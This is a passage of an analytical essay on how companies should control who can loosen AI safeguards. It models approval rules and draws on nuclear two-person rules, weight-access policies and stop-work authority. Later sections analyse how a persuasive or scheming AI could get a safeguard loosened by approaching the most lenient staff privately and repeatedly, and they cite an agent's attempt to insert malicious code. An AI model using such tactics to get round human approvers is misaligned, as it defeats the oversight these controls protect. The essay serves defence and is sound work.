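Many reviews leave no sign of such participation. Voss, a software blogger, reports figures from a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of changes without comment. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* examines careless approvals, which programmers call "LGTM smells" after the abbreviation for "looks good to me" that often accompanies them. An approval without comments can be sound, especially if the change is small. But Voss reports that signs of carelessness were about three and a half times as common in reviews without comments, and that programmers more often changed their code again after those approvals, so the reviewer had approved something different from what the company eventually used.

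Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews a change more carefully. Graphite, which sells code-review tools, found in *PRs merged after minimal review* that 8.4% of all accepted changes had approvals from several reviewers but no comments from any of them.

### When approval becomes a formality

The calculations so far assume that people judge a request just as carefully when someone else will also judge it. But each approver may rely on the other. Two approvers who each let through 14% of harmful requests give about the same protection as one who lets through 2%, because 14% of 14% is about 2%. If sharing responsibility makes each approver let through more than 14%, adding the second approver increases the risk.

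Checking requests in sequence can make this worse. Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing a project in stages saves work, since the second person sees only what the first has approved. With the error rates used above, and one harmful request in twenty, the second approver would skip about a quarter of the requests. But that approver would also know that a colleague had approved all the others, much as the second nurse in Sydney already knew what the syringe was supposed to contain. For dangerous loosenings, having both approvers review every request without seeing each other's answers is worth the extra work.

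A record that someone approved a request usually doesn't show whether they reviewed it carefully. How quickly they approved it is more informative, since someone who approves a ten-page request in forty seconds hasn't read it. minware's *Rubber-Stamp Reviews*, a guide from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, recommends looking for approvals within minutes of a request, repeated comments with no substance, and major changes that prompt no discussion.

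Refusals are another useful sign. An approver with the error rates used above would refuse about 24% of requests, and would have only a 0.4% chance of approving twenty in a row. Two such approvers, judging independently, would disagree on about 31% of requests. Real rates will differ, and good requesters learn not to submit hopeless requests. But if two approvers have agreed on all of the last hundred requests, the company is probably getting only one independent judgment.

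The company can use the planted requests from which it estimates p to test whether seeing a colleague's approval makes second approvers more likely to approve. It tells half of the second approvers that a colleague has already approved the request and shows the other half no earlier decision. If the first group approves more often, the company should hide first approvals from second approvers.

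## Removing the power to act alone

Group approval protects a safeguard only if nobody can loosen it without that approval. A company can forbid people to act alone, or it can set up its systems so that one person's change has no effect. xAI relied on a review process for Grok's prompt, and in May 2025 somebody bypassed it.

In the model, a rule lowers p, each person's chance of a false approval, while a system that enforces the rule lowers the number of people who can act alone. If a rule cuts p from 2% to 0.5% for each of forty people, at least one of them will still approve a harmful request 18% of the time. If the system instead accepts only changes that two of three named approvers have agreed to, a harmful request will pass 0.12% of the time, even with p still at 2%.

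### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the American two-person rule for nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In Minuteman missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to reach both.

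Two careless people could ignore the requirement to stay together, but even a careless officer can't turn both keys alone. The requirement that each person understand the task also matters, because someone who doesn't understand it can't catch the other's mistakes.

The two-person rule guards against a rogue or confused officer but not against a president's misjudgment. The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and launch crews check only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. A company has the same gap if two engineers must approve any change to a filter but the chief executive can order both of them to approve one.

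### How software enforces a second approval

Multi-party authorisation applies the same idea to software. Suppose an engineer wants the company's AI system to be able to email one customer. She submits the exact change, with a reason and an end date. A named approver signs in with their own security key, reads the change, and accepts or refuses it. If they accept, the server checks that the approver is on the list and isn't the engineer. It then makes the change through an account that no member of staff can use, and reverses it on the end date. A separate log, which neither person can edit, records the request, the decision and any change.

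The approval has to apply to the exact text of the change, or the engineer can alter it afterwards. She also has to lose her old access to the mail settings. Companies can easily put this off, because the new procedure seems to work even while the old access remains.

Whoever administers the approval system can often switch it off. On GitHub, a company can require a review before anyone changes the main copy of its code, but administrators are exempt by default. Even if the company removes the exemption, an administrator can restore it. In the worked inventory, five people could give others permission to edit the settings. If those five could also edit the approval system, and everyone else lost the power to act alone, the risk of a false approval would still be 10%. Changing the approval rules should therefore require the same agreement as the loosenings those rules control, and people other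 than the system's administrators should run the log.

Some powers are hard to police this way, such as a master key for restoring the system after a failure. The cryptographer Adi Shamir described a solution in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say y = 7 + 3x, and gives three people one point each from (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock. A more complicated curve can require three people, or any other number. But whoever sees the reassembled key can use it alone from then on, so the company has to replace it after each use.

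### What AI developers do with model weights

AI developers have published precise two-person rules for access to model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

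Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are so large, a low enough limit should make copying them slow enough for someone to notice. This protection doesn't depend on anyone judging a request correctly, though Anthropic called the first version of the limit preliminary.

The two-person control is mainly a defence against theft, because it makes an attacker who has taken over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. The security standard behind it does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes everyone who requests access through the two-person control. A second person may well catch a colleague's honest mistake, but the standard doesn't promise to stop a colleague who is determined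 to steal the weights.

### What they do with other safeguards

The rules for other safeguards are less precise. For code that handles weights and security, Anthropic requires additional reviews on "some changes" and makes particular teams responsible for critical parts, but doesn't specify how many reviewers are needed. It also uses its AI system, Claude, to help review routine changes. Customers whose scientific work overlaps with dangerous subjects can get exemptions from some filters. The document describes how Anthropic vets these customers, but not how many employees must approve an exemption.

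From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched them off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises a risk report by the company. The same setting switched off the logging, so nobody could see what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters.

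Anthropic later had Claude search everything these people had written. Claude marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, but nearly all came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the system. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web doesn't say who chose the setting or whether anyone approved it, so this may not be a case of the unilateralist's curse. Still, one setting removed a safeguard for 50,000 people during the same eleven months in which Anthropic required two people to agree before an employee could reach the weights, which were protected by a different safeguard. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

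Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names the people who must agree to larger decisions. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate oversight body.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Accept a risk report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
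| Accept a risk report that relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks | The board and the Trust as well |
| Change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Use a new model inside the company before finishing its alignment audit | Responsible Scaling Officer alone |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets that the company has met or dropped. The text, which Anthropic retired in October 2026, deliberately gave the officer sole authority to allow temporary internal use and said that the officer "usually will" do so. Anthropic limited this authority by requiring staff to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a reasonable time, which is a sensible protection if the model can do little damage in the meantime.

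OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to document safety before they continue certain training runs, so that training stops unless somebody makes the case for carrying on. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally used models only in some cases, and decisions about whole models don't determine who can mute one of a model's alerts.

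Developers have a reason to say little about the controls that stop one person from changing a safeguard alone. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some passages, partly to avoid helping attackers. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes that developers report signs of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company lacks such a control or just hasn't published it. Someone inside the company can find out by trying to make a harmless change alone.

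The roadmap also sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development at Anthropic. AI would search the records for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. The searches could reveal people missing from the list of those with sole authority, but wouldn't remove anyone's power to act alone.

### Letting one person stop the system

A needless stop usually does less harm than a harmful loosening, which is a good reason to let one person tighten a safeguard but require several to loosen it. If stopping also required agreement, someone who noticed a danger would have to persuade colleagues who hadn't.

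OpenAI followed this pattern after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It paused its most advanced models all at once on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company later assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. Tighter security also brought significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

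OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if Control Room fails. This matters because stopping a monitoring system loosens a safeguard if the models keep running without it.

### When needless stops cost too much

Suppose any of forty people can stop the system, and each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm after each small update. Someone will stop the system needlessly after 55% of updates, or about 140 times a year if the company releases an update every working day.

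Requiring two people to agree would cut the figure to 19% of updates, but the company would also miss more real dangers. If the signs of danger are subtle and each person has only a 5% chance of noticing them, at least one of the forty will notice 87% of the time, but two or more will notice only 60% of the time. If one update in a thousand is dangerous, one person should be able to stop the system alone only if missing a danger is more than about 1,300 times as bad as a needless stop.

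The cost of a needless stop depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose each hour costs the company $1,000. If reviewers can restart the system within an hour, letting one person stop it is worthwhile when the danger would cost more than about $1.3 million. If the review takes a week, that threshold rises to about $226 million. So a company that wants to give forty people a stop button also has to pay for someone to review stops promptly, including at night.

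Restarting the system loosens a safeguard, so it needs the named approvers. With these numbers, they would see more than 600 needless stops for every justified one. They would soon expect every alarm to be false, much as testers in Anthropic's coding study blocked fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless ones. Quick reviews would make this problem worse. Whoever stops the system could write down what they saw, so that approvers have something specific to check. Giving staff better information about what normal behaviour looks like could also reduce false alarms.

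### Stop-work authority in industry

Several industries already give everyone the power to stop work. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck of an American aircraft carrier could suspend flight operations immediately, and had a duty to do so when something looked wrong. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they didn't punish honest mistakes and often publicly praised people who turned out to be right.

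Toyota limits the disruption from stopping its production line by having a quick review first. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving to a fixed point and stops there only if they haven't solved the problem. This approach would suit an AI system that makes slow, visible mistakes, but not one that might email a customer list to a stranger during the delay.

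People with stop-work authority don't always use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig could stop any job they thought unsafe. In April 2010 the crew and BP's supervisors explained away a failed pressure test and carried on. The well blew out that evening and eleven people died. A confused or deferential group can fail to stop even when each member has the power to, so the calculation that treats forty people as independent is too optimistic about real dangers.

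These examples show how stop-work authority operates, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents. If a company's own record shows that nobody has stopped the system in a year, staff may be afraid of the consequences or may not know that they are allowed to stop it. A practice stop would show whether the button works and whether anybody feels able to press it.

### Emergencies and borrowed access

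Requiring agreement causes the most trouble when someone has to loosen a safeguard quickly. Most emergencies call for stopping the AI system instead, but there are exceptions. If a hospital's system refuses to answer a question about an overdose at 3 a.m., the doctor can't wait for a committee to meet.

Naming more approvers than the rule requires reduces this problem. If each approver answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, a rule that requires two particular people will produce a decision in time 81% of the time, and a rule that requires any two of three will do so 97% of the time. The hospital also needs another way to get the answer, such as a telephone line to a poisons specialist, so that nobody has to choose between helping a patient and keeping a safeguard in place.

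Many companies keep an emergency account as a last resort. In the worked inventory, eight people know its password. If they were the only people left with sole authority, the risk of a false approval would be 15%, which is much lower than 55% but far higher than with a few named approvers. The damage is limited if the account alerts other people as soon as someone uses it and works for only an hour. The company should also count how often people use the account, because if staff use it every week, it has become the normal way to make changes.

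Shared credentials also undermine approval, because a system that checks only the password can't tell who entered it. One employee who knows a colleague's password can request a change and then approve it. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key for its models that they weren't supposed to have. According to The Next Web, the key gave access for about two weeks to one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip and closed it within a day. Physical security keys and short-lived permissions make credentials harder to share.

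AI agents' accounts need the same limits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a guide to governing AI that developers use internally, warns that a company might unknowingly hand its research over to "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue unintended goals. Such systems could gradually accumulate access. If an agent can both propose a change and operate the approver's account, it has the power to act alone that the company took away from its staff.

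### Sagan's objection to extra guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. An extra guard might be a thief or a saboteur. Guards may also relax because they expect the others to be watching. Managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which cancels the benefit.

The danger from a dishonest approver depends on what that person can access. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thief, ten people give about a 1% chance of at least one thief, and fifty people about a 5% chance. So a company that gives each new approver a copy of the weights, or the ability to edit the filter, may well make itself less safe. An approver who can only approve or reject requests adds much less danger, because they can't loosen any safeguard alone, though they still learn about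 sensitive requests.

Sagan's point about relaxing applies even when everyone is honest, as with the nurses in Sydney who told each other what the syringe contained. His point about risk-taking is harder to address. Managers may connect an AI system to the payments database because a second person now has to approve each payment. If that person mostly clicks "approve", the company has taken on a new risk and gained little protection.

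Other researchers viewed redundancy more favourably. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts, provided the parts can fail separately. Rochlin and colleagues saw something like this on aircraft carriers, where many people checked each landing through several channels at once. Those crews trained constantly and could see almost immediately when something had gone wrong. People who approve AI permissions may never find out that something has gone wrong, so Landau's condition is harder to meet and the carriers' success may not carry over to AI safeguards.

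Sagan's argument applies most strongly to adding a fourth or fifth approver with the same training and information as the others and direct access to the safeguard. It applies much less to replacing forty people who can act alone with three who can't. Sagan didn't conclude that extra guards never help.

### Power and dissent

Taking sole authority from forty people gives more influence to whoever remains. If the chief executive appoints the approvers, sets their pay and can dismiss them, their agreement may add little to the chief executive's judgment. Staff may also feel that they have lost their only means of resisting a bad policy.

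Anthropic partly recognises the problem of executive power. Its policy recommends that, once AI can do most AI research, developers restrict even the chief executive's ability to get round internal rules on using AI. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and the company says that whether it follows the recommendation itself may depend on what its competitors do. The chief executive is also one of the two people who accept its risk reports. The check would be stronger if the board appointed at least one approver and saw every refusal that an executive later overturned.

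Staff who lose the power to loosen safeguards can still be allowed to stop the system, refuse to carry out a change and report a concern outside their own chain of command. Anthropic's policy lets employees report possible breaches anonymously, offers them more than one recipient, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says at least 200 employees will see the unredacted risk reports. These promises are useful only if employees believe them, and those who fear for their jobs may not trust them.

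The doctor who thinks the hospital's system refuses too many questions is also a dissenter, and under an approval rule can no longer fix the problem alone. The doctor needs a prompt answer with reasons, and a way to appeal to people who didn't make the original decision. Otherwise, staff may paste patients' details into an outside AI system, where none of the hospital's safeguards apply.

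## How a persuasive AI raises the risk when it talks with many staff

A sales manager who wants an exception can speak to only a few colleagues a day. An AI assistant that the whole company uses can argue for the exception with all forty people who could grant it at the same time, and try each of them again the next morning. If each person can grant the exception alone, the safeguard fails as soon as the AI persuades the most easily convinced of the forty.

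An AI may argue for loosening a safeguard for ordinary reasons. A coding agent may need wider access to finish a job, or the sales team may have asked the assistant to write its case for the change. Training may also have left the AI with goals that its developers never intended. Whatever the reason, the more staff the AI talks with, the more likely it is to persuade at least one of them.

### Why one convinced person is enough

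Suppose talking with the AI raises each person's chance of approving a harmful request from 2% to 5%. The chance that at least one of the forty staff approves it then rises from 55% to 87%. A manager who asked around would hardly notice the change, because on average 38 would still refuse, compared with 39 before.

In the probability model, the AI can do this by making everyone's estimate more favourable by only about 0.4 standard deviations, which lowers the error needed for a false approval from 2.05 standard deviations to 1.64.

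Shifting people's estimates is one of five ways in which the AI can raise the risk. The table shows each of them separately.

| What the AI does | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches more people: puts the request to all forty instead of the three official approvers | 6% | 55% |
| Shifts estimates: raises each person's p from 2% to 5% | 55% | 87% |
| Tries again: makes three arguments, each of which people judge afresh | 55% | 91% |
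| Chooses whom to approach: asks the five most lenient people instead of five average ones | 10% | 49% |
| Talks to people privately: nobody learns that others refused | 19% | 55% |

The figure for repeated attempts is an upper bound, since people tend to give the same answer again. But a new argument gives them a reason to reconsider, and an AI can produce new arguments very easily.

The figure for choosing whom to approach uses the earlier split between 35 strict people and five lenient ones, where each lenient person has a p of 12.5%. The risk from approaching all 40 people is 57%, and most of it comes from the five lenient ones. If the AI also shifts those five people's estimates by 0.4 standard deviations, the risk from talking to them alone is 73%.

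The last row assumes that hearing of one refusal would lower everyone else's p from 2% to 0.5%, but nobody else hears of a refusal made in a private conversation. This can happen even if the AI hides nothing. An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations will put the same request to the fortieth person as to the first, and the fortieth won't know that others have refused. A visible record of refusals, which a panel of named approvers also needs, would help.

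*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI with something to hide risks leaking part of its plan each time it tries to persuade someone, because some people are harder to persuade than others. Suppose the AI approaches the forty one at a time, each person who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting it, and a report ends the campaign. The risk that the AI succeeds then falls from 55% to 27%. If it approaches only the five lenient people, the risk falls only from 49% to 45%, because it often succeeds before anybody reports it. Encouraging staff to report odd requests is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace finding out who the lenient people are.

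### Mistaken advice without deceit

These calculations apply whether or not the AI is lying. Suppose the assistant has read an out-of-date contract and tells staff that customers have agreed to receive automated emails. If this argument raises each person's p to 5%, the risk is 87%, the same as if the AI had invented the contract.

An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that deceptive tactics sometimes add little to an AI's persuasiveness. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the rest talked to an AI with a hidden goal of influencing their view. One version of the AI was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals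 to fear and guilt, and the other was told not to deceive people or invent facts.

On public policy, the version told to manipulate and the version told not to deceive both influenced people more than the cards did, and the two did not differ significantly. Manipulative tactics appeared in 30% of the first version's responses and 9% of the second's. In finance and health, instructions to manipulate made the AI more effective on some measures, and the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views about supplements. Neither version was a sincere adviser, since both had a hidden goal, but a company that checks its assistant only for lies and threats could miss much of its influence.

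An AI can also mislead people by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that persuasion may often work this way. In its example, an AI wrongly tells a politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to support the claim, but AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the emails. Similarly, an engineer who asks a colleague for a second opinion may get the assistant's opinion again if the colleague has also talked to the assistant.

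Giving everyone the same argument also makes their errors more alike. The 87% figure holds only if people's errors remain independent after they talk to the AI. If half of the error variance is shared, the risk is 44% when p is 5% and 25% when p is 2%. Under sole authority, an AI that finds a different argument for each person is therefore more dangerous than one that gives everyone the same argument.

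### How accurate advice lowers the risk

An AI that talks with everyone can also make them all better informed. Suppose five people can each approve the harmful request from the model (V* = −1), and good advice halves the spread of their errors. Each person's chance of approving it falls from 16% to 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of them does falls from 58% to 11%. Each person also becomes less likely to refuse a request that is as good as this one is bad.

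Information and pressure have different effects on people's estimates. If the assistant tells everyone that the system recently sent one customer's prices to another, people who were too optimistic become warier. If it truthfully tells them that two other safeguards would catch such a mistake, people who were too pessimistic relax. Repeating that the launch is on Friday only makes everyone more favourable. The table shows the effect of advice that combines information and pressure.

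| Shift towards approval | Risk if errors keep their usual spread | Risk if advice halves the spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 58% |

An adviser that halves people's errors can therefore be somewhat biased and still make the company safer. In this example, the benefit disappears when the shift reaches 0.5, half the size of the harm.

Advice can help even if it is sometimes badly wrong. Suppose the AI recognises 95% of harmful requests, and its warnings cut each person's p from 2% to 0.5%. It recommends the other 5%, which raises p to 20% for those requests. Someone among the forty will almost certainly approve a harmful request that the AI recommends, but the overall risk is 22%, compared with 55% without advice. The advice would do more harm than good only if the AI recommended more than about 45% of harmful requests.

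Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured how much a persuader can help or mislead people. People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either another person or the AI Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People working alone got 70% of answers right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. An AI that argued equally hard either way would need to be right in about 55% of cases to leave people no worse off.

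Most useful assistants should manage that on everyday questions. It's less clear that they would on requests to loosen safeguards, particularly if the AI makes the request. A person can also write a request to fool the assistant, which would push its error rate well above 5%.

People may be less likely to accept an AI assistant's important advice if it comments on every request. In an experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who had given a wrong answer accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time at first, but only 41% of the time after receiving advice on every question. Among experts whose AI sometimes declined to advise, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

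The assistant may also be the only participant that hears from all forty people. If the company lets it share what it has heard, it can tell an enthusiastic employee that 39 colleagues have refused and explain why the most worried objected. This would help counter the unilateralist's curse, which private conversations can otherwise make worse.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with some very good human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

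The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

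The AI seems to have beaten the human debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

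A company could apply this result by limiting how much an AI can write in support of a request. An approver who receives fifty words and a link to the evidence may be harder to overwhelm than one who receives a page of arguments. The limit would have to cover the whole exchange, or the AI could spread the same arguments over several messages.

The persuasion also affected how much people donated. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

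When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline gives little protection to a safeguard that one person can switch off in seconds. But it strengthens the case for exceptions that expire, because someone then has to judge the request again after much of the first conversation's influence has gone.

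Developers can make models more persuasive, but doing so can make them less accurate. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual, and both made the models' claims less accurate. A company should therefore be careful about rewarding an agent for getting its requests approved, since this could teach it to persuade staff rather than inform them.

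### Persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to a paid discussion of a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks over eight weeks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot throughout, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

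Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. One reason for the gap was that the covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject. But the third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings were no more persuaded than the bottom third, even though they had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations.

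We can put these figures into the model, where the standard deviation of people's estimates of one request equals the standard deviation of their errors. If the forty people's estimates shifted as much as the voters' opinions did, covert persuasion would raise the risk from 55% to 58%, and one open conversation with each person would raise it to 84%. This is only a rough guide, because changing an opinion about basic income is different from changing a decision about a safeguard.

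The comparison suggests that the situations to worry about are those where the request is part of the assistant's work. For example, a user has to answer a coding agent that asks permission to change the mail settings. An assistant that had to steer a conversation about spreadsheets towards the email filter would probably fail, and might annoy people. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

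### How much people differ

When any one staff member can loosen the safeguards alone, how persuadable the most persuadable person is can matter more than the average. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's arguments for the wrong answer 46% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Some of that spread was luck, since each person heard only about five such arguments, but luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of roughly 23 points. So some people really were much easier to mislead than others.

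It may be hard to tell which staff are most easily persuaded. Velez and colleagues found a larger effect among people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations) than among others (0.021), but the difference could easily have been chance. In the debating experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This measures only AI's advantage, so it doesn't show how far informed people moved overall.

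An AI used in a workplace would have better information about staff than these general traits provide. If it handles approvals, it may have a record of who grants exceptions, how quickly, and at what time of day. The company has the same record and can look for lenient staff before the AI does.

Repeated attempts at persuasion seem to become less effective, at least when people can recognise bad arguments. With each question in the quiz, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, but they followed its right advice about as often as before. After someone had firmly rejected a wrong argument, they followed Claude's advice 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Staff who never find out that an exception did harm have less chance to become wary in this way.

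### What happens when staff push back

A careful employee might question the AI before approving anything, but Walsh writes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that this can prompt more persuasion. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its answer, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. It then used a wider range of tactics.

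This study is better evidence of GPT-4's tactics than of their effect, because a model can argue harder without changing anybody's mind. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, notes that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Current models may respond differently. He also notes that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of what the researchers called persuasion may have been a reasonable defence of a reasonable choice.

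The researchers' advice is still sensible. They recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI criticise the answer. Before loosening a safeguard, an employee could look at the system's log or ask whoever maintains the safeguard. Asking more questions of the AI seeking the change mostly gives it more chances to argue.

### From paid participants to trained staff

Trained staff should be harder to persuade than most people in these studies. They know their systems and may lose their reputation or their job over a mistake, while survey participants lose nothing by changing an answer about British policy. If 48% of reluctant staff gave way, as the survey participants did, the chance that at least one of three people would give way would be 86%. When each of the three can loosen a safeguard alone, that seems much too high a risk for a request that any of them understood.

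*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points among non-experts judging art, but by only 7 points in a professional dermatology task. The dermatology participants were also better at keeping a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, but much less likely to accept the AI's help when their own answer was wrong. The two tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that training helps people resist bad advice and also makes them less likely to accept good advice.

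Having a stake in the decision doesn't always make people more careful. A salesperson who needs the exception to meet a target would be glad to hear that it's safe. The AI then only has to give them a reason to do what they already want to do, which is probably easier than changing a voter's mind.

Workplaces also remove some of the limits that kept persuasion weak in everyday use. Staff may consult the same assistant for years, and its good advice on other matters gives them a reason to trust it. Many requests concern technical details that the AI has examined and the employee hasn't. The employee also has to stay persuaded only long enough to click "approve" once, whereas a political campaign needs voters to remember its arguments until election day.

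The experiments make it very plausible that an AI could move some staff by the 0.4 standard deviations needed to raise p from 2% to 5%. They don't show that it would succeed with a dangerous request, or how often an AI would try.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a real attempt by an AI agent, in July 2026, to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused it, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. Agents took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 test runs, under deliberately permissive conditions, and the institute couldn't be sure when they understood that their actions were real.

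Experts disagree about how effective such persuasion would be. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, asked eight researchers how much a scheming AI, compared with a non-scheming one, would raise the chance that someone makes a decision that weakens human control of AI. Their estimates averaged about 20 to 30 percentage points. For one decision, they ranged from less than 5 points to more than 30, partly because some researchers assumed that monitoring would catch the attempt and others didn't. If each approver's chance of a false approval rose by 20 points, there would be a 53% chance that at least one of the three official approvers would wrongly approve. The 20-point figure comes from eight people's guesses, which are weak evidence but a good reason to measure the effect.

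A company can measure how much an AI's persuasion raises p with the planted requests it already uses to estimate p. It sends half of the approvers a harmful request with a plain description, and the other half the same request with an AI's best case for it. To reliably distinguish a p of 2% from one of 5%, the company would need nearly 600 responses in each group, so it may do better to start with requests that fool more people.

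## Whether group approval holds when the AI has persuaded the approvers

When each member of staff has sole authority to loosen a safeguard, an AI that argues for loosening it has to convince only the most easily persuaded person. If every approver must agree, it has to convince even the one who is hardest to persuade. Suppose again that talking with the AI raises each person's chance of a false approval to 5%. At least one of forty people then approves a harmful request 87% of the time, but two named approvers both approve it only 0.25% of the time. That low rate depends on the company naming the two approvers, because if any two of the forty can approve the request, it passes 60% of the time.

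These figures assume that approvers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the AI gives all of them the same misleading argument.

### One argument that convinces everybody

Let c be the chance that a harmful request comes with an argument that convinces every approver. This treats shared error as all or nothing. If a voting rule would let through a fraction R of harmful requests when errors are independent, the total risk is

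c + (1 − c) × R

The risk can't fall below c under any rule that accepts a unanimous yes. In the table, c is 1%, chosen for illustration, and each person's independent chance of a false approval is 5%.

| Rule | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if c is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of forty | 87% | 87% |
| Any two of forty | 60% | 60% |
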